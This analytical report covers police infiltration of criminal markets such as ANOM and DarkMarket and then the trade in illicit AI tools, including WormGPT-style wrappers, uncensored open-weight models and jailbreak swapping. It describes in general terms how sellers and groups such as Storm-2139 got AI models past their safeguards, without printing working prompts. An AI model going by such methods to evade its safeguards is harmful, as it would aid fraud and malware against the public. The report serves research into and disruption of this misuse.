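Posts written after the drug market Archetyp closed in 2025 show both distrust and adaptation. Global Initiative reports that Archetyp's users overwhelmed a smaller market, Abacus, which suffered outages and disappeared within weeks in a suspected exit scam. On the forum Dread, people shared instructions for closing accounts and replacing their identities and communication tools. Moderators briefly pinned to the front page a post for readers who had only five minutes to destroy everything. Users were clearly afraid, but their fear led them to take precautions that will make them harder for police to find next time.

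Other criminals retreat into smaller circles and vet newcomers more strictly. According to Gibson, Russian-speaking criminals have struggled to replace the relationships they had built around the forums XSS and RAMP. Losing these relationships could be more damaging than losing the site, because a website can reopen in days but its members may need years to find partners they trust. However, Gibson's article also reports an increase in observed data breaches, so the loss of trust has not obviously reduced crime.

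### Who is missing from these accounts?

Like the Reddit posts about Hansa, these accounts mostly leave out people who quit, but records of activity can partly make up for this. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* followed dealers before and after Operation Onymous and found that many retired, while others adapted. It concluded that the effect was limited in time and scope, which is similar to the conclusion of *Like aspirin for arthritis*. Some of the dealers who seemed to retire may have returned under new names.

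Posters may also lie. A seller wants customers to think business is normal, and a user who expects police to read the forum might claim to have stopped. The total number of posts is no more reliable as a measure of fear. *Sheeps clothing of deep dark web operators* reports that posts on dark web forums rose steadily after 2019 and then surged from 2021, the year of the ANOM announcement. The pandemic may explain some of that growth, and frightened people may post more as they look for advice or a new market.

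Police statements have the opposite bias. The announcements about DarkMarket and ANOM list arrests, seizures and threats prevented, but omit estimates of how many crimes the targets committed during the operation or how many people took their place. On 8 June 2021, the day after the ANOM takedown, a US official said that it had "created lasting disruptive impacts", though it was too early for anyone to know whether they would last. Police also have little reason to publicise an infiltration that failed, so the known cases are probably more successful than average.

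Journalists' interviews can fill some of these gaps, but much of the detail about DarkMarket comes from Mularski himself. His claim that he avoided committing crimes, for instance, is plausible but hard to check.

### When does an opportunity become entrapment?

Entrapment means, roughly, that the state caused a crime that would not otherwise have happened. In the United States, entrapment is a defence if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents sent a Nebraska farmer letters from invented organisations for more than two years before he ordered illegal material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was willing to break the law before the agents first contacted him.

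English entrapment law focuses mainly on what the police did. Entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can halt a prosecution if the police went too far. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords asked whether officers had done more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime. It upheld the conviction of a man who readily sold heroin to an undercover officer. In a case heard at the same time, officers had offered a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin. The Lords thought the trial judge had been right to stop that prosecution.

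Canada's Supreme Court has applied similar principles to the internet. In *R v Ahmad* (2020) and *R v Ramelson* (2022), it held that before police offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime, they must reasonably suspect either that person or a well-defined place, such as a phone number or a section of a website. A forum devoted to stolen cards would probably meet this test more easily than a general discussion site where only a few members break the law.

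Under any of these tests, watching people commit crimes they had already planned is unlikely to count as entrapment. DarkMarket's members came to trade stolen cards, and ANOM's customers arranged their own drug deals. Decoy booters raise more doubt because they may attract curious teenagers who would never have found a real one. But if police only warn these visitors, no court has to decide whether they were entrapped.

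ANOM's distributors have a better entrapment argument than its customers do. The FBI created the product, and US prosecutors then charged people with racketeering for selling it to criminals. Prosecutors would probably answer that the distributors were willing from the start. Ayub, for example, had already served time for the same business, and the four who pleaded guilty in early 2025 admitted that they knew the phones would help traffickers move large amounts of cocaine. All eight distributors extradited by then pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the FBI had induced them.

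### Can courts use the evidence?

An infiltration can frighten people even if it produces no convictions, but the fear may fade if defendants go free. Courts in several countries have therefore helped determine how much of a threat ANOM still poses to its former users.

A US court refused to exclude the messages because it found that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, did not apply to these defendants. They were foreigners extradited to the United States. The decision doesn't settle whether the FBI could run a similar network for people in the United States.

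German courts at first disagreed over whether Anom chats could be used as evidence. The regional court in Memmingen acquitted a defendant in August 2023 because it could not check how the FBI had obtained the chats, as Gesetze Bayern's *Chatverläufe des Krypto-Messengerdienstes "ANOM" unterliegen einem Beweisverwertungsverbot* (2023) records. Courts in Frankfurt and Saarbrücken had accepted such evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2025), then ruled that judges could use the chats. According to a press release quoted by BDK, a German detectives' union, the court reasoned that the phones were so expensive and sold so exclusively to criminals that buying one was itself grounds for suspicion. The Memmingen acquittal still stood because the BGH (2025), in a second ruling, rejected the prosecution's appeal on procedural grounds.

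The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against another conviction in September 2025. According to a summary in the law journal HRRS, the court saw no constitutional objection to relying mainly on ANOM messages. Both top courts presumed that the unnamed European country hosting the server had followed the law, because they had seen no evidence that it hadn't.

Six days after that decision, the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published such evidence. *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* (Althaus and Samek, 2025) summarises the newspaper's report, which identified the country as Lithuania. In October 2019, a judge in Vilnius had allowed police to copy data from a server, apparently without knowing that her country's police were renting it for the FBI. Emails seen by the newspaper suggest that investigators deliberately left out both that the FBI had developed the phones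 and that the copying would be continuous.

The lawyers Althaus and Samek argue that the German courts gave defendants an impossible task by requiring them to show that a foreign procedure was unlawful while the name of the country and the court order remained secret. Even now, a defence lawyer can't make Lithuania hand over its files, and the journalist who saw the documents can refuse to name his sources. The argument is strong on fair trials. The courts replied that states should normally trust each other's legal systems, but this is less convincing if the judge who authorised the copying was herself misled. However, the newspaper's account doesn't suggest that the messages were fake, and the Federal Court of Justice also gave weight to the public interest in solving serious crimes.

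Australia changed the law while a challenge to the police interception of ANOM messages was under way. Two defendants argued that police had intercepted their messages unlawfully, and on 7 November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear their appeal. A fortnight later, the government introduced a bill declaring that police had obtained such messages lawfully, according to AUSPUBLAW's *AN0M in the High Court*. Parliament passed it within days. The High Court unanimously upheld the new law in *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025). That made the appeal pointless, so the court did not decide whether the messages would have been lawful evidence without the new law.

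ANOM's former users have therefore been in danger for years. In July 2026, a Perth court sentenced a former lawyer to prison for trying to obstruct justice in encrypted messages with a motorcycle gang. *Former Perth lawyer jailed over encrypted messages with bikie gang* (Doraisamy, 2026) links the case to Operation Ironside, the Australian part of the ANOM investigation.

### Who is harmed while police run the service?

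Police who run a criminal service have to let some crime continue, or users will notice. The FBI says the DarkMarket operation prevented $70 million in losses by identifying compromised accounts. It has not published an estimate of the fraud members committed during those two years with cards they bought there.

The usual defence of the operation is that members would have traded elsewhere if the FBI had closed DarkMarket in 2006. Many members probably would have, since several similar forums existed. But the FBI may also have made DarkMarket more attractive by protecting it from attacks. In his closing message, Mularski, still in character, boasted that it had become the leading English-language forum for doing business. Any extra trade that his management brought in would count against the operation.

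Violence is harder to justify as a side effect of an investigation. In 2008, while Mularski was running the server, Cha0 kidnapped and tortured an associate who had talked to the Turkish media. Nothing suggests that the FBI knew about the kidnapping in advance or could have stopped it. But the case shows that police can't control what users of their platform do to each other, even when officers are reading the messages.

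The FBI says it dealt with more than 150 threats to people's lives during the ANOM operation. Police might never have heard of most of them otherwise. But ANOM carried an average of about 45,000 messages a day, in dozens of languages, and the copies reached the FBI through another country. Agents could easily have missed a threat or read it too late, and the published figures don't include such failures.

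The phones also helped criminals destroy evidence. Distributors could remotely wipe a phone after police had seized it, and some did. The FBI still had its copies of the messages, but an officer outside the operation might have found an empty phone and lost a case.

Informants create a different risk. Poulsen notes that in 2004 the US Secret Service used an informant to run a similar operation on ShadowCrew, and that the informant went on to commit more crimes. That risk was lower on DarkMarket because Mularski was an FBI employee, but ANOM again depended on an informant, this time from the criminal phone business.

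Revealing an operation can also put people in danger. Hakan Ayik, an Australian fugitive, had recommended ANOM to other criminals without knowing who ran it. After the announcement, Australian police publicly advised him to give himself up for his own safety. An operation that makes criminals distrust each other may lead some to take revenge on whoever persuaded them to join, and police have to consider that risk when they plan the announcement.

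## The market for illicit AI tools: what measurement studies found

ANOM's customers could not check the security of the phones they bought. People who buy illicit AI tools have a similar problem, because it is hard to tell a chatbot built for crime from an ordinary one instructed to act like one. Since 2023, researchers have bought such tools, identified the models behind them and read thousands of forum discussions. They found common models sold under new names, sellers who took payment and delivered nothing, and few signs of paying customers, although security companies describe a growing trade.

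### Four kinds of supply

The same model can reach a criminal in several ways, and each requires trust in different people.

| Kind of supply | Who offers it, and where | Price | What the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrappers | Small sellers on hacking forums, darknet markets and their own websites | About $65 to $199 a month in 2023; as little as $8 for one service in 2026 | The service exists, uses a capable model and keeps its customers' secrets |
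| Resold or stolen accounts and credits | Forum members | Roughly capped by the official price | The login works, and neither its owner nor the AI company will cancel it |
| Altered open-weight models | Hobbyists and some companies, on public model-sharing sites | Free to download; some websites charge for access | The model does what its description promises |
| Free tools and shared prompts | Forum members and users of chatbot-hosting sites | Nothing | The tool still works and does not harm the person who runs it |

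A wrapper's operator can read every request before passing it on. If the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI, the company also receives the requests and can cut the operator off, which ends the service for every customer at once. Some operators instead run an open-weight model, so no AI company can cut them off, but customers still cannot see which model is answering.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots. Many users quickly reach their usage limits and look for a cheap premium account, while others want help getting around a ban. An ordinary AI subscription costs $20 to $50 a month, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* ("Novice attackers are being sold ordinary AI models as hacking software", 2026). Few people would pay more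 than that for a resold account unless they couldn't get their own. Sellers can also sell the same account to several buyers, as with stolen bank logins.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to trust an operator. Nobody else sees the requests, and no company can withdraw the model. But running the model takes a powerful computer and some skill, so people who lack either have a reason to pay a website to run it for them.

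Forum members also give away jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a lawful chatbot ignore its safeguards. But the company that runs the chatbot can make them useless at any time.

### What happened when researchers tried to buy

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade, and takes its title from the researchers' term for malicious AI applications. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering the period from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised an AI service for crime. Those 25 promoted 14 services from 11 sellers, and ten of the services had appeared in July or August 2023.

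Most of the services charged a monthly fee, from about $65 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. Two charged a one-time fee, of $10 and $150, and two sold messages in batches. Sellers undercut one another, and EscapeGPT's seller claimed it was cheaper and better than WormGPT, the most prominent service. All the services cost less than conventional malware such as the Charybdis worm, which sold for $399.

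The researchers asked for free samples before buying anything and received two. They then paid for ten more services and got access to seven. The sellers of the other three, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, took the payment and never provided access. At that rate, a customer who paid $100 per order would spend about $143 for each tool received. The extra $43 is the kind of tax that Herley and Florêncio saw in the trade in stolen cards.

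Three of the ten paid orders failed, but ten orders are too few for a precise estimate. The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The observed rate of 30 percent is higher than the estimated 12 to 17 percent for drug markets such as Hansa, but the difference could be due to chance.

Some sellers may have refused to deal with the researchers out of suspicion. DarkBERT's seller became alarmed when the researchers asked what the tool could do, and declined the sale. Suspicion probably doesn't explain why the researchers didn't get access to WormGPT, because several forum members complained of the same problem. But the DarkBERT case shows how fear of investigators can make cheating easier, since a customer who sensibly asks detailed questions before paying can look like an investigator.

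The usual signs of a trustworthy seller were little help. Most of the sellers' accounts dated from after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to promote AI services, so their owners had little reputation to lose. WormGPT's seller had an older account, in use since January 2021, but did not deliver to the researchers either. Only ten of the 25 listings had any feedback. None of the listing pages carried a scam report, although users complained elsewhere about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD.

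WormGPT still made money. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments made to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, totalling $28,325, an average of about $337. Some customers may have paid to other addresses, but 84 payments is a small number for the best-known product of its kind. Its developers soon closed it, blaming media pressure.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had failed in January, when OpenAI retired the older models they relied on. The users of these three services, like the customers of booters that resold attack capacity, depended on a supplier they had never dealt with. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so newcomers to the market would have found advertisements for several tools that no longer worked.

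### Did the tools work?

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, which presumably showed the products at their best, and made each request three times. The share of responses containing malicious code that could be compiled into a program ranged from 5 percent for XXXGPT to 67 percent for EscapeGPT.

Price did not predict quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month, and 22 percent of its responses contained code that compiled, compared with 57 percent for Evil-GPT, which sold for a one-time payment of $10.

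Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system, and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked against a copy of the system. More than a third of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and the same number only fetched a web page about it. Seven programs did succeed on a much easier target, a training site with deliberately vulnerable software.

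The services' phishing messages were also mediocre. In an online survey with 83 valid responses from US adults, participants identified 78 percent of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 percent of ordinary phishing emails. For fake websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. Participants were generally suspicious, flagging 39 percent of the harmless emails too. The survey left out senders' addresses and web links, which people often use to spot a fake.

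These results are poor evidence of what criminals can do with AI now, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and their successors are far better at programming. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), an article about a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, reports that AI agents already take part in real cyberattacks. Buyers probably still face the same problem, however, because they can't tell from a tool's name or price which model it uses.

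### Uncensored models that anyone can download

In the next large study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for open-weight models that lacked effective safeguards. Their data run to 1 July 2025. They could not install and test every model, so they trained a program to classify each one using its description and the models and data its developers had built it on.

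The program classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these, and all produced harmful content. On average, the 84 answered 69 percent of a set of harmful questions, compared with 23 percent for 22 models with safeguards. The number of new uncensored models each month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

The total exaggerates how much choice criminals have. About three quarters of the models (8,647) were copies compressed to run on cheaper computers. Without these, fewer than 3,000 remain. The download figures probably overstate criminal interest too. The most popular model had nearly 20 million downloads, but it was a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral that never had safeguards, and most people who downloaded it presumably had no criminal purpose.

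The researchers also looked for websites that let people use these models without installing them. They began with 853 sites that advertised uncensored AI, narrowed these to 188 likely candidates, and identified the models behind 65. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Most were for entertainment, including 37 that offered sexual role-play. Only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

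Customers had to pay for about 59 percent of the uncensored open-weight models on offer, even though anyone could download the same models for free. Some sites also hid which models they were selling. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service, relabelled two free models as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". It charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month and reserved better-known models such as GPT-4 for the higher tiers. The service reported more than 14,000 active users, but the researchers found only 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying. They treat this as a minimum, since few customers are likely to announce a subscription.

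The trade was much smaller on the underground forums. Lin and colleagues identified 32 listings that involved uncensored models among 16,106 on Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. Twenty promoted an application. In the other 12, experienced users explained for free how to set up a private alternative to paid services such as WormGPT. Sellers on these forums therefore compete with free products and with users who help others set up their own.

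Free alternatives were already popular in 2023. Besides the commercial services, *Malla* examined 198 free chatbots on the public hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT that people had built to produce malicious content. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots without a malicious purpose. After the researchers reported the malicious chatbots, 70 percent on Poe and 86 percent on FlowGPT remained available.

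### What forum members say about "Dark AI"

Buying a tool shows whether it works, but gives little idea of how many people want it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied demand using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages.

The researchers searched the archive for AI-related words and kept 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. The search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads had little to do with AI. A computer program grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions. A later extension continued the data to 10 July 2026 and added 575 threads for close reading.

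Forum members use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots marketed for crime. Sellers usually claim that the safeguards have been removed. Developers advertised new Dark AI tools on most major forums until late 2024, although discussion of them had been falling since early that year. Hughes and colleagues found that most posts were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. Many reviewers said the tools were not particularly useful. The researchers found no significant evidence that a beginner had used one of the tools to learn hacking or to build working software.

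One developer who closed a much-publicised product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could have achieved the same with a free model. The researchers slightly altered the quotation.

Interest in WormGPT, the best-known brand, was modest, with fewer than 25 threads mentioning it at any one time. No AI topic that the program identified exceeded 100 threads in a month. These topic counts are too low because the program could not assign every thread to a topic. It left 44 percent of the threads in one forum's dedicated AI sections ungrouped.

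Most users preferred legal products. They used ChatGPT and its competitors much as legitimate programmers do, to fix errors and write routine code, which rarely required a jailbreak. From January 2026, many adopted Anthropic's Claude for general programming. Beginners complained that they could not get useful results without the skills they had hoped to avoid learning.

Those who did want forbidden answers grew frustrated. After late 2024, jailbreaks for the mainstream models became hard to find and usually worked for no more than a week. Many users turned to open-weight models, but these were slower and generally worse. The researchers conclude that safeguards add real difficulty and delay even when determined users can get around them. They are openly critical of the AI industry and its claims, so their finding in favour of its safeguards is more persuasive than the same finding from an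 AI company would be.

Hughes and colleagues' interpretation of falling interest is less certain. People may stop discussing a tool because it has failed, or because it works and no longer needs explaining. Discussion of using AI to mass-produce web articles also peaked early and then declined, and they think this was because the method had matured. They treat Dark AI differently because its reviews were poor and nobody seemed to be selling the add-ons, guides and support that usually grow up around a successful criminal product.

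They also studied forums that anyone can join. A skilled group with a good private tool would have no reason to advertise it there, and some of the trade may have moved to Telegram or Discord. An earlier study they cite, based on 160 threads collected by security companies, also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI. It too relied on forum posts, so it may have missed the same people.

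### A growing trade, according to security companies

Reports from the security industry in 2026 give a different impression. In June, Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. In August, the security company Trellix described MessiahGPT, a service marketed to criminals for producing ransomware, phishing kits and other malware (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). In September, Sophos reported finding Luciferus, an uncensored AI service, on sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Its seller offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Underhill (2026), in *DIG AI*, describes another uncensored tool, which researchers identified on the dark web in 2025.

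These companies sell protection against cybercrime, so they benefit when customers take a new threat seriously. Hughes and colleagues warn that the companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major development. Their reports can still be accurate. Sophos found, for example, that Luciferus could generate malware, which some of the services in *Malla* could not reliably do.

But a new brand is weak evidence of new customers. The number of services can grow while each sells very little, especially when a seller needs only a free model, a website and a menacing brand name. Of the 14 services of 2023, fewer than half of those the researchers obtained survived until the following spring, so counting launches alone would have exaggerated the market's growth.

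Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. The forum data end on 10 July 2026, before the reports on MessiahGPT and Luciferus appeared. If better open-weight models revived the trade in the second half of the year, the data could not show it.

MessiahGPT cost $8 a month, according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys") (Antipov, 2026). WormGPT had charged about €109 a month three years earlier. Akerlof's theory of lemons would predict this fall of more than 90 percent if buyers had learned to distrust sellers, but cheaper computing and free competition would also lower prices. Two services are too few to establish a trend, and others still charge far more.

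An $8 subscription costs less than half as much as the cheapest ordinary AI subscription in the range that CNews gives. At that price, the customer is probably getting a small open-weight model that costs little to run, unless the operator has stolen access to a better model or strictly limits its use.

### Fakes, rebadged models and borrowed names

The best recent evidence of what such sellers deliver is a study by Positive Technologies and ITMO University, published in December 2026. The researchers found general-purpose models being sold for $60 to $700 as specialised AI for cyberattacks, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). Leaked source code let them look inside one service.

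The service ran an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. Hidden instructions told the model to pretend it was an AI without restrictions. The advertisements promised automatic scanning of computers for ways to break in, and viruses that change their form to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid.

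Like other security companies, Positive Technologies has a commercial interest in making threats look large, but its evidence here makes the threat look smaller. However, the evidence comes from a single service, which may not be typical. A service with weak security is more likely to leak its code, and its operators may have been careless about the product too.

Sellers also routinely rebadged existing models in 2023. Lin and colleagues linked BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT to older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT used a free uncensored model. They identified the models behind EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT partly with a program that recognised each model's style and was right 87 percent of the time in tests, though other evidence supported the same conclusions.

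A customer who buys a rebadged open-weight model may still get fair value if they could not have set it up themselves, and if the model is good, the tool could be dangerous whatever its label. This will matter more as free models improve. Коммерсантъ reports that Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that open-weight models already perform comparably to closed systems on cybersecurity tasks. The harm to trust comes mainly from invented features and from buyers discovering that they paid for something they could have had for free.

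Buyers can learn little from the names of these services. Of the 14 services in *Malla*, 12 had "GPT" in their names, and the other two, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, echoed Google's BERT and Bard. Sellers also reuse one another's names. In 2023 a service called DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50 messages, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a forum member giving away the code for a different tool with the same name. An illegal business cannot sue over a trademark, so a customer who hears good things about a brand may buy from someone else using its name. A buyer who knows an AI service only by name cannot check the seller's identity the way drug buyers can with a seller's encryption key.

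Scammers have followed demand towards lawful models. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in obvious scams, which forum members also noticed. Most were fake offers of access to Claude or of upgrades to its more expensive "max" plan. These offers are easy to believe because the product is real and well known, so the buyer only has to be fooled about whether the seller can supply it.

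Beginners are the most exposed to fake criminal AI tools. An experienced programmer can soon tell whether a tool produces working code, and can often use a lawful or free model instead. A beginner who hopes the tool will replace those skills can't judge its output. If beginners are the main buyers, sellers of fake tools earn most of their money from people who would have posed little threat even with a genuine one, at least while using it still took expertise.

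## Whether these methods could disrupt the sale of illicit AI tools

Some services that sell AI tools for crime retain paying customers, so police still have some trust to undermine, even though many sellers already cheat their buyers. Since 2023, a journalist's article has apparently driven the maker of WormGPT out of business, and Microsoft has used American courts against two other operations, Storm-2139 and EvilTokens. Exposure and account bans seem able to ruin particular sellers, but they would probably have much less effect on crime, because many customers can switch to a free model or an ordinary chatbot.

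### How publicity closed WormGPT

According to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, a seller calling himself Last advertised WormGPT on Hack Forums on 28 June 2023 and announced its closure six weeks later, on 9 August. The day before, Krebs on Security (2023), a website run by the journalist Brian Krebs, had traced the seller's old nicknames to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who agreed to an interview.

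Accounts differ on why he gave up. Outpost24, a security company, points to the timing of the article, and Information Security Buzz also links the closure to it. Baron and Wojtyla (2024), in *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, don't mention Krebs. They stress that more than 100 news sites had covered the tool and that its author wanted to avoid liability.

The interview suggests that general publicity led the programmer to change WormGPT and that being named led him to abandon it. The service's Telegram channel complained about unfair coverage at the end of July, before Krebs named him, and by the time of the interview WormGPT was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime. But he told Krebs that he saw a "bright future" with WormGPT, so he probably wasn't planning to close it within days. The booter provider who quit after a personal email from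 US police reacted similarly to being singled out.

Krebs on Security reports that about 200 customers had paid by then. Some had bought yearly or lifetime licences. A yearly licence cost €550 and a monthly one €100, so someone who bought a yearly licence on the first day got only six weeks of use from it. Two monthly payments would have cost €200. Customers who remember this have a reason to pay by the month, which leaves sellers with less money up front.

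People kept using the service's name after it closed. Someone offered to buy the project moments after the closure, rivals launched Evil-GPT and Wolf-GPT, and scammers set up fake Telegram channels. Baron and Wojtyla report that buyers came to suspect that several successors were only ChatGPT under a new name. Some of these tools refused illegal requests. Many users then went back to swapping jailbreaks. The closure may have added to the distrust of paid tools, but people still wanted AI and found other ways to get it.

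The seller of FraudGPT, who claimed more than 3,000 sales on darknet markets since 2019, also withdrew, deleting all their advertisements for AI tools from 3 August 2023. The reason is unknown, but it cannot have been the Krebs article, which appeared five days later. The seller may have worried that a doubtful product would damage the reputation they relied on for other sales. If so, established sellers may be easier to frighten out of the AI trade than people who use their accounts only to promote AI tools.

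### Storm-2139 and the ten John Does

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of taking part in Storm-2139, its name for a network that resold access to AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that members collected customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to get into services such as Azure OpenAI Service. They altered the services' capabilities and sold access, along with instructions for producing forbidden content. Much of what the buyers made was sexual imagery, often of celebrities.

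The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the network's chat channels began guessing who the "John Does" were. Someone posted a link to what they said was a leading member's LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and one accused a group of running a service with over 3,500 users on stolen keys. Other people published the lawyers' personal details and photographs. In February, Microsoft named four alleged developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

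Microsoft may have caused more suspicion by suing ten unnamed people than it would have by naming them. If the defendants had been named, the other members could have seen that they were not on the list. Instead, everyone was left wondering whom Microsoft had identified and who might be helping it. Police had exploited the same kind of uncertainty when they hinted that LockBit's leader was talking to them.

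Microsoft considers the reaction a sign of powerful deterrence. It shows that members distrusted each other, but those who wrote to the lawyers may have wanted to shift blame or harm a competitor. Publishing the lawyers' details looks more like retaliation than fear. Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which calls the network FizzDogg, that it cut off the group's income, but it gives no figures for the lost income, the members who quit, or the customers who found another supplier.

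### EvilTokens, an AI service with paying customers

EvilTokens earned much more than WormGPT. The service opened in February 2026 and stole the tokens that keep people logged in to their email. Its AI chatbot then searched the victims' inboxes for payments to divert and suggested whom to impersonate. Customers paid $1,500 to join and a recurring $500 subscription. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports about 1,000 users and more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue, almost 40 times as much as researchers had traced to WormGPT.

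Under a court order of 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled other domains. Kapko reports more than 175 disabled domains, while Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports 150. London police arrested two men on 18 September and later released them on bail. Neither article mentions a decoy or a covert takeover. Microsoft had told the police about the alleged operators in August, but secretly running the service would have meant letting customers keep raiding inboxes.

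WormGPT's customers could replace it fairly easily with a free model. EvilTokens also supplied login pages, a way to steal tokens, and customer support, which a free model does not provide. Police could damage trust in services like this, because customers keep paying and depending on the operator. The companies involved gave police information about some of the customers, and police could send them personal warnings like those sent to booter users.

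Customers may, however, switch to another tool when a popular one goes down. Microsoft acknowledges in *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) that attackers often do this, but argues that sustained pressure keeps any single service from staying dominant. Yet the phishing service Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025, CyberScoop reports. Microsoft's disruption of a competitor, Fake ONNX, in November 2024 may have helped Tycoon, but it is impossible to tell without knowing Tycoon's earlier share.

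Microsoft and its partners disrupted Tycoon in early 2026, at about the time EvilTokens opened. By September, EvilTokens was among the most widely used services of its kind. The timing is consistent with Tycoon's customers moving to EvilTokens, but it doesn't show that they did. The articles on EvilTokens appeared a week after the court order, which was too early to tell where its customers would go.

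### When an AI company cancels what a seller has sold

AI companies can interfere with this trade without acting against the market itself. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) commits the company to measures such as disabling the accounts of malicious users it identifies. A customer who bought one of those accounts from a reseller is left with a login that no longer works, and if the account belongs to a wrapper, all of the wrapper's customers lose the service at once.

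This comes close to a delivery attack. The buyer often can't tell whether the seller cheated, sold the same login to several people or lost the account to a ban. In the experiment by Gallo and colleagues, unexplained losses of this kind cut sales by 18 percent. Changes to a model can similarly disable a jailbreak after someone has sold it. OpenAI broke three criminal services in January 2024 by retiring older models, although it presumably had other reasons for doing so.

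Illicit access to AI should be easier to disrupt than a drug delivery, because an AI company can monitor every account on its own service. Escrow gives buyers little protection, because they normally release the money once the login works, and the company may ban the account later. If, for illustration, a resold account had a 20 percent chance of being closed each week, a buyer who paid for four weeks would get about 2.4 full weeks on average, roughly 40 percent less than they paid for.

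Bans could also favour the largest seller, as lost deliveries did in the experiment. At the same invented rate, a wrapper with one account has a 20 percent chance of going offline in a given week. A wrapper with three accounts has a 0.8 percent chance of losing them all that week, if the bans are independent, and it can move its customers to any account that survives. A company can remove this advantage by linking a seller's accounts and closing them on the same day. A fix to the model affects large and small sellers alike.

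Sellers who use several companies' models are harder to disrupt. If the companies don't share what they know about a seller, a ban by one of them may only cause a short interruption. EvilTokens used models from more than one company, and OpenAI was among the partners that helped Microsoft disrupt it.

The company also has to decide what to tell the account's user. If it says it closed the account for abuse, the buyer learns that someone is watching, but also has reason to think the seller supplied a genuine login. If the account stops working without explanation, the seller looks dishonest, but the buyer doesn't learn that someone is watching. Closing accounts can also harm legitimate customers. Storm-2139 used credentials belonging to real customers, who would suffer if a company closed their accounts instead of replacing the stolen keys.

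Microsoft's policy includes no figures on how many accounts the company has closed or what their users did next. The closest evidence comes from its action against Storm-1152, a group that had created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's websites and servers cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. The company doesn't say how long the drop lasted, and fewer fraudulent sign-ups don't necessarily mean less crime.

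### Matching the methods to the supply

The table applies five police methods to the four kinds of supply. These are judgements based on how the methods worked elsewhere, since few have a track record against AI tools.

| Method | Wrappers | Resold or stolen accounts | Altered open-weight models | Free tools and shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
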